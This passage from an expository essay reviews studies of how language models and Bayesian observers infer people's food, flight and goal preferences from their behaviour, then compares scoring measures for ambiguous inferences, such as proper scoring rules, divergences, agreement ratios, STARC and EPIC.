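| Reflexion (the model reflects on its answers) | 0.3% | 10.4% |
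| ReAct (reasoning in repeated rounds) | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| All the LAIP steps in one prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |

Direct prompting gave the expected hypotheses less weight than they had before the walker took a step. ReAct and Reflexion raised the probability that she preferred Chinese food, which she ended up eating. An observer could easily make this mistake by looking at what she ate and ignoring where she was heading before she knew what was open.

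When the Japanese restaurant is closed, only one ranking fits the path, so that version tests only whether a method finds the expected answer. The version with the restaurant open is a better test of whether a method avoids committing to one ranking too readily. The walker's moves were identical in both versions, but LAIP gave the ranking Japanese, Chinese, Mexican 48.4% of its weight when the restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. However, 58% of LAIP's weight in the open version went to hypotheses other than the three the researchers picked out, so it didn't clearly favour their interpretation either.

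In both versions, LAIP also changed its weights most at the informative step, the walker's first move after she could see whether the Japanese restaurant was open. With the restaurant closed, this change was 0.47 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap between the old and new weights), and the next largest was 0.30. This timing is useful evidence because a method could give a good final answer for poor reasons.

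### Ten paths and seven language models

In their second study, Gelpí and colleagues tested seven language models on all ten paths, with one fixed set of hypotheses. They compared the models' probabilities with those of their ideal observer. The table shows the correlations.

| Language model | LAIP | LAIP, but the model does the final calculation | Told to think step by step | Direct prompting |
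|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

GPT-4o did slightly better when it did the final calculation itself, so arithmetic was not its main difficulty. It improved because it had to work out what the walker would do under each hypothesis. Telling it to think step by step didn't achieve this. The smaller models needed both this step and the program, and GPT-3.5's correlation disappeared without the program.

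This study is a much better test of ambiguity than the first, because the number of rankings that fit a path ranges from zero to six. An observer who always named one ranking with confidence couldn't match the ideal observer on all ten paths. The researchers also reported the total weight each method gave to the rankings that fit paths 1 to 8, but this doesn't show how the weight was divided among those rankings.

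No people took part in either study. Gelpí and colleagues argue that the language models' answers probably match human intuitions, because LAIP with GPT-4o agrees closely with an ideal observer and the food-truck participants agreed closely with a similar one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two sets of answers that correlate at 0.94 and 0.90 with a third could correlate with each other at only 0.70. Even that minimum applies only when all three sets cover the same questions, and here the questions were different.

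The language models also date from 2023 and 2024, so their poor results with direct prompting are weak evidence of how later models would do on the same walks.

### What Alice had for lunch

The corridor has only three kinds of food, but a real observer may have to think of the possibilities first. Gelpí and colleagues tested this with a story in which Carol must book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's surprise party. Carol doesn't know what Alice likes, but sees her choose a meal on four occasions:

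- in the food court at work
- on a job downtown, near a Chinese neighbourhood, with Thai and Malaysian restaurants further away
- in a small town that has only fast food, coffee and doughnuts
- on a day off when she is ill and needs something plain

Gemma 2 played Alice, whose tastes included Thai and Indian food. She ate Thai food once, and on the other three occasions circumstances kept her from eating what she liked. GPT-4o played Carol and wrote 20 hypotheses and, for each scene, six things that Alice might do. Alice's actual choice was a sentence of free text, so a program measured its similarity to each of the six before updating the weights of the hypotheses.

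LAIP gave the Thai and Indian food hypotheses a combined 37% of the weight, while direct prompting gave them less than 5%. Direct prompting put 62% on three other hypotheses: that Alice loves comfort food, that she is careful with money, and that she prefers simple home cooking. LAIP gave those three only 3%. It had estimated that almost anyone would eat a burger in a town that sells little else, so Alice's burger hardly changed its weights. The same reasoning applies to path 10, where only one restaurant is open.

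The result for Indian food may be partly luck. Alice never ate any, yet it received 18.5%, almost as much as the Thai food she ate (18.9%). Mexican food, which she didn't eat either, received 14.5%. Alice's lunches gave Carol good reason to think of Thai food, but little reason to think of Indian food rather than Mexican. In this story, the researchers gave credit for a true answer whether or not the evidence supported it.

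### Recommending flights

A language model can also learn to make such inferences without a program that applies Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has a fixed weight for each feature, chosen from five possible values, and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. There are up to 625 combinations of weights, and many of them fit the first few choices.

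Suppose a user picks a cheap morning flight over two expensive evening ones. Someone who cares only about price would make this choice, and so would someone who cares only about leaving early. The two would choose differently if the cheapest flight in the next round left late at night.

Qiu and colleagues trained one version of a model on the users' true choices and another on the recommendations of an ideal observer, which are sometimes wrong because the observer has too little evidence. The second version learned more. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues confirmed this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (2026), then looked inside both versions to find out why. They mainly studied the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and found the same pattern in two other small models.

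| | Trained on the ideal observer | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation agrees with the ideal observer | 84% | 69% |
| Agreement when a formula uses the model's decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |
| Correlation with the ideal observer's uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Responds correctly to an inserted belief | 77% | 52% |

The untrained model agreed with the ideal observer about a third of the time, as often as guessing would. The first row tests only the expected answer. Very different beliefs about the user can lead to the same recommendation, so an observer can recommend the right flight without noticing the other possibilities.

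The third row is the most informative about ambiguity. When the choices so far left the ideal observer unsure which flight was best, the model trained on the observer's recommendations tended to be unsure too. Its mistakes were also more reasonable, because when it was wrong it gave an average of 52% to the ideal observer's second choice and 17% to the third, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Both models were still more decisive than the ideal observer.

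The training data is one likely reason for the difference. A model trained on true choices gets the right answer as its target even when no observer could have worked it out from the evidence. The ideal observer's recommendations are the best guesses someone could make from that evidence alone.

The second row shows how well each model uses its own estimates of the user's preferences. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to read these estimates from the models' internal activity, then gave the estimates to a formula that picks the best flight. For the model trained on the ideal observer, the formula did hardly better than the model itself, so the model's remaining mistakes seem to come mostly from imperfect estimates. For the other model, the formula did nine percentage points better, so that model had information about the user that it wasn't using.

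The researchers then inserted a belief directly, for example that the user strongly wants a low price, and checked whether the recommendation changed only when it should. The model trained on the ideal observer got this right 77% of the time, but the other model was close to chance. When they gave the second model beliefs taken from the first, its score rose from 52% to 61%. The improvement was only partial, so the two models also differ in how they use beliefs.

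How the better model updates its beliefs is less clear. Bayes' rule gives the same result whether an observer revises the weights after each round or considers all the rounds at the end. When the researchers blocked the internal connections that don't fit round-by-round updating, the model's agreement with the ideal observer fell from 84% to 56%. Blocking those that don't fit a single calculation at the end reduced it to 68%. The model's method is probably closer to the single calculation, but not identical to it.

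The simulated users never made mistakes, so their preferences are easier to infer than those of real travellers. When the researchers replaced three of a user's choices with random ones, both trained models' inferences matched the ideal observer's less often.

### Questions about people at home

The best-known scores for this kind of inference come from MMToM-QA, a benchmark published in 2024. Each question describes someone looking for an object in an apartment and offers two possible answers about what the person believes or wants. The next table combines results from Gelpí and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues used a training method that rewards a model for weighing several hypotheses.

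| Observer | All questions | Questions about goals |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4 | – | 34.0% |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | – | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o, thinking step by step | 61.4% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking step by step | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 73.5% | – |
| AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash | 80.2% | – |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), trained by Zhang and colleagues | 77.8% | – |
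| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| PDDL-Mind with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9% | 89.0% |

The researchers prepared the material in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Newer versions of all the commercial models have come out since these tests. Still, there is a clear gap between models that answer directly and the same models with added structure. The best combinations of model and structure now score higher than people.

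GPT-4 scored 34% on questions about goals, where guessing would give 50%. On one group of these questions, where the person's beliefs change during the search, it scored 2.7%, so it must have been choosing the wrong answer consistently. An error that Yi and colleagues describe suggests how this can happen. Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o answered that she was looking for chips, but someone who wanted chips would probably have taken them.

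Yi and colleagues argue that the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can follow a story. In their system, PDDL-Mind, a language model translates the story into a starting situation and a list of actions. An ordinary program then carries out the actions, skips any that are impossible and records what each person has seen. The language model answers from that record. GPT-4o scored 77.4% on the translated story without the program and 88.3% with it.

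These gains support their argument, but the language model still made errors when reasoning about goals and beliefs. The researchers examined 40 questions that the full system got wrong on this benchmark and a similar one. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27, the language model drew the wrong conclusion from a correct record, as it did about Karen.

Even a perfect score would show little about how a model handles ambiguity. The question offers two answers and asks which is more likely, so a model that rates the right answer slightly more likely gets the same mark as one that rates it certain. The model also never has to generate a third possibility. People scored only 74% on the goal questions, but we can't tell whether they reasoned badly or the stories were ambiguous.

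### Acting before the goal is clear

A helper who has to act while someone is still working can't wait for a complete path. Zhang and colleagues used this situation to test whether a helper does better by keeping several hypotheses about what the person wants. Their helper watches a simulated person do a household task, such as setting a table, and fetches things the person may need. The score is how much faster the two finish than the person would alone.

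The helper made the work 19.1% faster when it used a small model that listed several possible goals and their probabilities. When the researchers trained the model to name only its best guess, the gain fell to 10.3%. It fell to 5.2% when they kept the list but removed the part of the training reward that favours spreading probability across the goals. The overconfident helper evidently lost time by fetching things for the wrong task. This is good evidence that keeping alternatives open is useful, though it doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate.

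In a simpler task, a person on a grid puts two coloured objects next to each other. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speed-up, because their predictions kept changing and the helper kept changing direction. The trained models gave a speed-up of 23% to 24.5%, but their instructions, unlike those for the other models, said that the person always fetches the nearer object first.

Twelve students also did four of the household tasks in a simulated apartment. The trained model made them 19.7% faster on average, compared with 2.6% for the same model without the training. Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, which was not significantly different from the trained model. This suggests the benefit extends to real people, at least on tasks with a short list of likely goals.

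When a helper guesses wrong early, we also need to know whether a better guess was possible. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) studied simulated pedestrians in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Each pedestrian walks to one of 24 places and has stable preferences, but some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. A Bayesian predictor that knew how the pedestrians choose routes, and had seen ten of each pedestrian's earlier walks, named the correct destination in only 34.8% of cases when half the path was visible and 67.7% when 90% was visible.

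Their own trained model reached 36.3% at the halfway point. The comparison suggests that most of its errors came from the path being so short. An observer who was confident about every pedestrian at that stage would have been wrong most of the time.

Doering and colleagues also trained their model to infer which places each pedestrian believed were closed, but it was much less successful at this. When they removed that part of the model, its accuracy in predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point. So a system can predict destinations about as well without inferring what people believe.

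## How to score an inference when several answers are right

Doering and colleagues' Bayesian predictor was usually wrong about pedestrians who were halfway along their paths, mostly because half a path provides so little evidence. Fair scoring has to separate errors caused by bad reasoning from errors caused by missing evidence, but scoring against one correct answer per question counts both the same way.

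### One answer key

Suppose an examiner shows an observer paths 1 to 8 from the corridor and marks each answer against the walker's generating ranking. One ranking fits path 1, two fit each of paths 2 to 4, and three fit each of paths 5 to 8. If the generating ranking is equally likely to be any of those that fit, an ideal observer can only pick one of them and hope. Its average mark is

(1 + 3 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/3) / 8 ≈ 48%

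Someone who ignored the walks and guessed among all six rankings would average 17%, about 31 percentage points below the ideal observer's average. With only eight questions, luck alone would typically move the ideal observer's score by about 16 points.

An average well above 48% over many such walks would be suspicious. For example, if the examiner always uses the alphabetically first ranking that fits, an observer who notices this habit can score 100% without learning anything more about the walkers.

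Narrower questions raise the highest achievable average score. An ideal observer averages 83% when asked only for the walker's favourite, and 100% when asked only about comparisons on which all the compatible rankings agree, such as whether the walker in path 5 prefers Japanese food to Chinese. But an observer who is wrongly certain of one compatible ranking also gets full marks on those comparisons, because they don't test whether the observer knows which preferences the path leaves undetermined.

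### Four answers to path 5

In path 5 the Mexican restaurant is closed and the walker passes the open Chinese restaurant on her way to the Japanese one. The rankings JCM, JMC and MJC fit. If they are equally likely, the ideal answer is A in this list:

- A gives each of the three rankings a third.
- B gives JCM 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each.
- C gives JCM and JMC a half each, and forgets MJC.
- D gives each of the three 0.2, and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the three rankings that don't fit.

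The table compares six ways of marking them.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-choice accuracy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability on the compatible set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Expected log score (higher is better) | −1.10 | −2.03 | −∞ | −1.61 |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from A (lower is better) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
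| Correlation with A | 1 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1 |

Top-choice accuracy depends only on the ranking with the highest probability, with ties broken at random, so all four answers get the same mark. The probability on the compatible set is fairer because it doesn't depend on which ranking the walker had. Gelpí and colleagues used a measure of this kind for paths 1 to 8. This measure shows that D puts probability on incompatible rankings, but it can't distinguish A from B. It also has a high baseline, since an observer who gives all six rankings equal weight on every path averages 40%.

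### Rewarding honest uncertainty

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the generating ranking. Answer B scores ln 0.9, or −0.11, if that ranking is JCM, and ln 0.05, or −3.00, if it is either of the other two. B averages −2.03 over the three cases, whereas A scores −1.10 in each.

The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors across all the rankings. Each error is the difference between the observer's probability for a ranking and the outcome, which is 1 for the ranking that generated the path and 0 for the others. B scores 0.015 if JCM generated the path and 1.715 if it didn't.

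Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution F gets the best expected score by reporting F. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well. They treat higher scores as better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower scores as better, so readers have to check the direction before comparing results.

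We can see why the log score is proper by splitting up its expected value. Write p for the true probabilities of the rankings and q for the observer's report. Then

Σ p ln q = Σ p ln p − Σ p ln(p / q)

The first term on the right depends only on the path. For path 5 it is −1.10, which is due to the missing evidence. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is never negative and is zero only if the report equals p. For B it is 0.93, which is due to B's overconfidence. The expected Brier score splits in the same way, into 0.67 for the path and 0.48 for B's error.

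An examiner therefore needs only one recorded true ranking per walk, even though several answers were defensible. On a single walk, B, the wrong observer, scores higher than A whenever the ranking B favours turns out to be right, which happens one time in three. Over four walks like path 5, each with a different walker, B has the better total 11% of the time, and over ten such walks, 2% of the time.

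Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. For example, a rule that awards the probability the observer gave to the true ranking rewards exaggeration. After path 2, with a prior that makes JCM three times as likely as JMC, an observer who honestly reports 75% for JCM and 25% for JMC expects a mark of 0.625, while one who reports 100% for JCM expects 0.75.

Answer C scores differently under the two proper rules. Its log score is infinitely bad because it gives zero probability to a ranking that is right a third of the time, but its Brier score is better than B's. The log score suits an examiner who thinks that ruling out a ranking that could be right is the worst mistake an observer can make. If a language model rounds small probabilities to zero, though, one such answer can make its overall log score infinitely bad, however good its other answers are. The Brier score penalises such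 an answer less.

Under both rules, the observer scores better by matching how often each ranking occurs among the examiner's walkers. If 60% of those walkers hold the ranking JCM, A is no longer the best answer to path 5. The examiner should either tell the observer how common each ranking is, or draw the rankings evenly and tell the observer that.

### Distance from an ideal posterior

An examiner who can calculate the ideal posterior can score an observer by comparing the observer's probabilities with the ideal ones, without recording the walker's true ranking. The score then doesn't depend on which ranking the walker happened to have. Gelpí and colleagues made this comparison using correlation, Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, a related measure that runs from 0 to 1.

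The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If p is the ideal posterior, q the observer's answer and m = (p + q) / 2, it is

½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m)

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they do not overlap. It stays finite even for C, because m gives some probability to everything that either distribution allows.

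Correlation is easier to interpret, but it can miss serious errors because it ignores how far apart the high and low values are. Answer D correlates perfectly with the ideal answer even though it puts 40% of its probability on rankings that the walk rules out. Pooling all the paths doesn't help, because an observer who moved only a fifth of the way from six equal weights to the ideal answer on every path would still have a correlation of 1. An examiner who reports correlation should therefore report a divergence too, as Gelpí and colleagues do.

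The larger difficulty is that someone has to decide what the ideal observer assumes. On path 4, everything is open and the walker stops at the Chinese restaurant. If the examiner assumes she doesn't mind walking, the ideal answer gives CJM and CMJ a half each. Another observer might believe that half of all walkers eat at the nearest restaurant regardless of their preferences. By Bayes' rule, this observer should give those two rankings a quarter each and the other four an eighth each. The divergence from the examiner's answer is 0.22, which is worse than B's mark on path 5, even though this observer reasoned correctly from a different assumption about how people behave.

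The prompt that Gelpí and colleagues print for their first study doesn't mention the benchmark's assumption that a restaurant has a 95% chance of being open, or whether the walker minds walking. A model that made other reasonable assumptions would have lost marks. An examiner can avoid this by stating every assumption in the question. If that would give too much away, the examiner can mark the answers against several ideal observers with different assumptions and check whether the same systems score highest.

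### Marking a list of answers

Many observers produce a list of possible answers without probabilities. Researchers in goal recognition have scored such lists for years. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) report how often the list includes the true goal (accuracy) and the average length of the list (spread).

Neither accuracy nor spread means much alone, since an observer who lists every goal is always accurate. Gusmao, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2020), in *The More the Merrier?!*, divide accuracy by spread to get one figure. In one of their tests, a method given a tenth of the agent's actions listed the true goal in 63.4% of problems, with 1.6 goals on the average list. When they included goals that scored slightly below the best, accuracy rose to 88.7% but the average list grew to 3.4 goals, so accuracy divided by spread fell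 from 0.40 to 0.26.

That ratio suits someone who wants a short list containing the truth. It is less suitable for finding out whether an observer understands the ambiguity. The agreement ratio does better at this. It compares the observer's list with the full set of correct answers, dividing the number of answers on both lists by the number on at least one of them. For path 5 the results are:

| Rankings named | Accuracy | Spread | Accuracy / spread | Agreement ratio |
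|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that fits | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two that fit | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All three that fit | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| All six | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

When three rankings fit the same path, accuracy divided by spread gives an observer who names one of them the same score as an observer who names all three. Only the agreement ratio gives the complete list full marks, and it deducts marks for both extra and missing rankings.

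To use it, the examiner needs the full set of correct answers, which is harder to define when agents waste steps. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, call this the reference solution set. A goal belongs to the set if some route to it fits the observations and is no more wasteful than the route the agent actually took. In their example, the agent took seven steps to a goal three steps away, so its route was 7/3 times as long as necessary. A second goal was also three steps away, but the shortest route to it that fitted the observations took nine steps. Since 9/3 is more than 7/3, only the true goal belongs to the set.

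Working out these sets takes a lot of computing, because the examiner has to find the best routes to every candidate goal, with and without the observations, but this only has to be done once per test. The results show how badly an answer key with only one goal would work. In block-stacking problems with 20 candidate goals, an average of 8.3 goals remained in the set when the observer saw 10% of an efficient plan, and 2.0 remained when the observer saw 30%.

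Readers also need to check how a paper defines accuracy. Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, tested five methods on maps from the computer game StarCraft. The methods named one goal per problem, to the precision reported. Their accuracies were 85% to 87%, but only 39% to 54% of the goals they named were right. If accuracy meant naming the true goal, the two figures would be equal. The accuracy figure probably also counts every wrong goal a method leaves out as a correct answer, as Pereira and colleagues' formula does. Naming one of the six corridor rankings at random would average 72% by that formula. Tesch and colleagues put more weight on the lower figure because it penalises false positives.

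A list of rankings doesn't show how probable each one is, and none of these formulas can correct for that. For example, a list doesn't distinguish JCM from JMC even if the prior makes JCM three times as likely. If walkers sometimes make mistakes, no ranking is completely impossible, so someone has to choose how improbable a ranking must be to be left off the list.

### Comparing reward functions

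Comparing the numbers in an inferred reward function directly with the true ones can be very misleading. In the park example, the two walkers' rewards look quite different, but they differ only by potential shaping and lead to the same choices.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that Joar Skalse, Adam Gleave and others introduced in 2023, removes such differences before comparing anything. One version works like this:

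1. Fix a simple policy, such as choosing each available option half the time, and calculate the value V of each state under it.
2. Replace the reward for each action by R + γV(next state) − V(current state), averaged over the possible next states. This shows how much better or worse the action is than following the fixed policy.
3. Rescale the resulting list of numbers to length 1, so that units don't matter.
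4. Measure the distance between the two lists.

Suppose the discount factor is again 0.9, each walker can also go home from the start, and the park has a café.

| Action | First walker's reward | Second walker's reward | After step 2, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the park | 0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Eat at the restaurant | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Eat at the café | 6 | 1 | −2 |

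The distance between the two walkers is therefore zero. If an observer infers the first walker's rewards correctly except for swapping those of the restaurant and the café, the distance from the truth is about 0.49, on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite preferences. This observer is right that she would rather go out than stay at home, but wrong about where she wants to eat. Skalse and Abate use a distance of this kind in their results on slightly wrong models of the agent, described earlier.

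The main attraction of STARC is a guarantee about behaviour. When the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is small, switching to a policy that is better under the inferred one can lose only a little under the true one, whereas a large distance means that some such switch would lose a lot. However, the examiner must know where each action leads to calculate the distance.

Gleave and colleagues published an earlier distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in 2020. It doesn't require knowing how likely each outcome is in the environment. EPIC removes shaping from both reward functions by averaging over a fixed mixture of states and actions, then turns the correlation ρ between the resulting rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2). This is useful when the observer's answer has to work in environments nobody has specified yet. But EPIC can't recognise every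 harmless difference. For example, shifting reward between finding a restaurant open and finding it closed is harmless if the average stays the same, but checking that requires knowing how likely the restaurant is to be open.

For a single choice among three meals, shaping amounts to adding a constant, so EPIC depends only on the correlation between the two lists of values. With values of 2, 1 and 0, and equal weight on each meal, JCM is 0.5 away from both JMC and CJM. But when every restaurant is open, mistaking JCM for CJM sends the walker to the wrong restaurant, while mistaking it for JMC doesn't change where the walker eats.

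Observers also can't improve their score on these distances by admitting uncertainty. After path 2, an observer who guesses between JCM and JMC has an average EPIC distance of 0.25 from the truth. An observer who reports the average of the two, with Chinese and Mexican food equally good, has a distance of 0.26 whichever is right. To reward honest uncertainty about reward functions, an examiner has to score the whole posterior.

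### Testing the answer on another day

All the measures so far need either a generating ranking or an ideal posterior. The examiner rarely has either for real people, since nobody can look up their true rankings. The examiner can instead wait for a person's next lunch choice and check whether the observer predicted it.

The choice of day decides what such a test can show. For the three rankings that fit path 5, these are the meals the walker would eat:

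| Closed on the new day | JCM | JMC | MJC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Japanese | Japanese | Mexican |
| Chinese | Japanese | Japanese | Mexican |
| Mexican | Japanese | Japanese | Japanese |
| Japanese | Chinese | Mexican | Mexican |

If the Mexican restaurant is closed again, all three rankings predict a Japanese lunch, and answers A and B both get a perfect score. A day with the Japanese restaurant closed is a much better test. A gives Chinese food a probability of one third and B gives it 0.9, so their expected log scores are −0.64 and −1.57. Answer C, which leaves out MJC, scores −0.69 on that day, almost as well as A. It fails on a day when everything is open, because it gives a Japanese lunch a probability of 1 and a third of these walkers eat Mexican food. For each pair of compatible rankings, a set of new situations should therefore include at least one where the two predict different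 choices.

The examiner can also let the observer act and measure the result. Suppose the observer books lunch for the walker when the Japanese restaurant is closed, and her first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0. An observer who believes A books Mexican, which is worth 1 on average, while one who believes B books Chinese, which is worth 1/3 on average. When all the restaurants are open, both book Japanese and do equally well.

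Decisions are a coarse test of belief, since an assistant who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure often do the same thing. For a helper this is arguably right, because ambiguity that never changes the outcome is harmless and needn't lower the score. But the result holds only for the decisions in the test, so an examiner who doesn't know what the inference is for should score the probabilities.

### People's judgements as the target

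A scorer could also ask a group of people what they infer from the walk and use the spread of their responses as the answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, argue for this wherever the aim is to test whether a machine judges as people do. They took 30 questions from each of nine existing tests of social reasoning, moral judgement, humour and similar abilities. Each question came with a single answer labelled correct, and they had 117 people rate each possible answer from 0 to 100.

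People agreed with the official label only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, slightly below chance. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labelled unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A machine that answered as most people do would have been marked wrong on that remark.

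Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a machine's whole distribution of answers with the human one. They object to majority votes because these discard the minority's answers. They also want each person to give graded answers, because an average can hide disagreement, as it could in the food-truck ratings. Their example is the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold, though hardly anyone was unsure.

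Scoring inferences against human answers is a problem when people share an error. Suppose most participants who watch path 10, where only the Japanese restaurant is open, conclude that the walker loves Japanese food. An observer who correctly says that all six rankings are still possible would then get a low mark for differing from them. Asking more people wouldn't help, since a larger sample averages out only independent errors. Ying and colleagues accept that human judgements contain biases and say there is no clear answer about which biases a machine should copy. They suggest that human answers matter most where there is no independent standard of correctness, and that copying human errors may be counterproductive where there is one.

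In the corridor example, once the assumptions are fixed, Bayes' rule gives the standard for scoring answers, regardless of popular opinion. But the assumptions include whether walkers mind an extra twenty metres and how often they change their minds halfway, and ordinary people may know more about that than the examiner does. It seems sensible to use human judgements to check the ideal observer's assumptions, and to investigate when the two differ. They may differ because the participants reasoned badly, because the model left out something they noticed, or because they understood the question differently. Ying and colleagues warn about the last in particular, because a confusing question can produce the same spread of answers as an ambiguous scene.

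A machine that matches the spread of human answers may still reach its own answers differently. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation behind them. They give the example of multiplication, where a lookup table and the usual method produce the same results. In the food-truck experiment, belief ratings alone barely distinguished inverse planning from the use of movement cues. To tell such methods apart, an examiner needs walks on which they predict different answers, such as walks with identical moves but different doors closed.

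### Choosing a measure

The purpose of the test narrows the choice considerably.

| What the examiner wants to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Are the observer's probabilities trustworthy? | Log or Brier score, averaged over many walks with a recorded truth |
| Does the observer reason correctly from stated assumptions? | Jensen–Shannon divergence from the ideal posterior |
| Does the observer see every possibility and no others? | Agreement ratio |
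| Is an inferred reward function safe to act on? | STARC if the environment is known, EPIC if it isn't |
| Will the inference help someone choose well? | Value of the resulting decisions, on days when the rankings disagree |
| Does the observer infer what people would? | Distance from the spread of human judgements |

Two of the ten corridor paths need separate treatment whichever measure the examiner picks. No ranking fits path 9, where the walker turns back although everything is open. The set of correct answers is therefore empty, so under the agreement ratio every ranking an observer names is wrong, and an observer who names none scores zero divided by zero. The examiner can still measure divergence from the ideal posterior, but that posterior depends heavily on which hypotheses the modeller lists and how they handle mistakes, as the longer version of the path showed.

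The reference solution set avoids being empty by allowing wasted moves, but this makes it not very informative. If the walker in path 9 goes on to the Chinese restaurant, she has made four moves when two would have been enough. An equally wasteful walker could have turned back at the same place and still been heading for either of the other restaurants, so all three destinations count as correct.

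A better solution is to add a seventh answer, that the walker has no strict ranking or isn't following it. The examiner can simulate some such walkers, tell the observer roughly how common they are, and apply the log score to all seven answers. Leaving path 9 out of the test would make marking easier, but it would remove the only walk of the ten that shows whether an observer can tell when all the candidates are poor explanations.

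All six rankings fit path 10, so the ideal answer is whatever the observer believed beforehand. If the observer gave each ranking a probability of one sixth, correlation is undefined because the ideal probabilities are all equal. The agreement ratio and the divergence can still be computed, but an observer who never learns anything from any path would get full marks on both here.

The examiner can deal with this by measuring how much the observer gained from watching:

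gain = ln(probability of the truth after the walk) − ln(probability of the truth before it)

With equal priors, the best possible average gain is 1.79 on path 1, 0.69 on path 5 and 0 on path 10. An observer who never updates the priors gets 0 on every path, which is the best possible score on path 10 but a poor one on the others. An observer who assigns probability 0.9 to one ranking after path 10 and 0.02 to each of the rest has an average gain of −1.49. The examiner should also show the observer paths 2, 5 and 8, in which the walker makes the same moves as in path 10. An observer who gives the same answer for all four paths is ignoring which restaurants were open.
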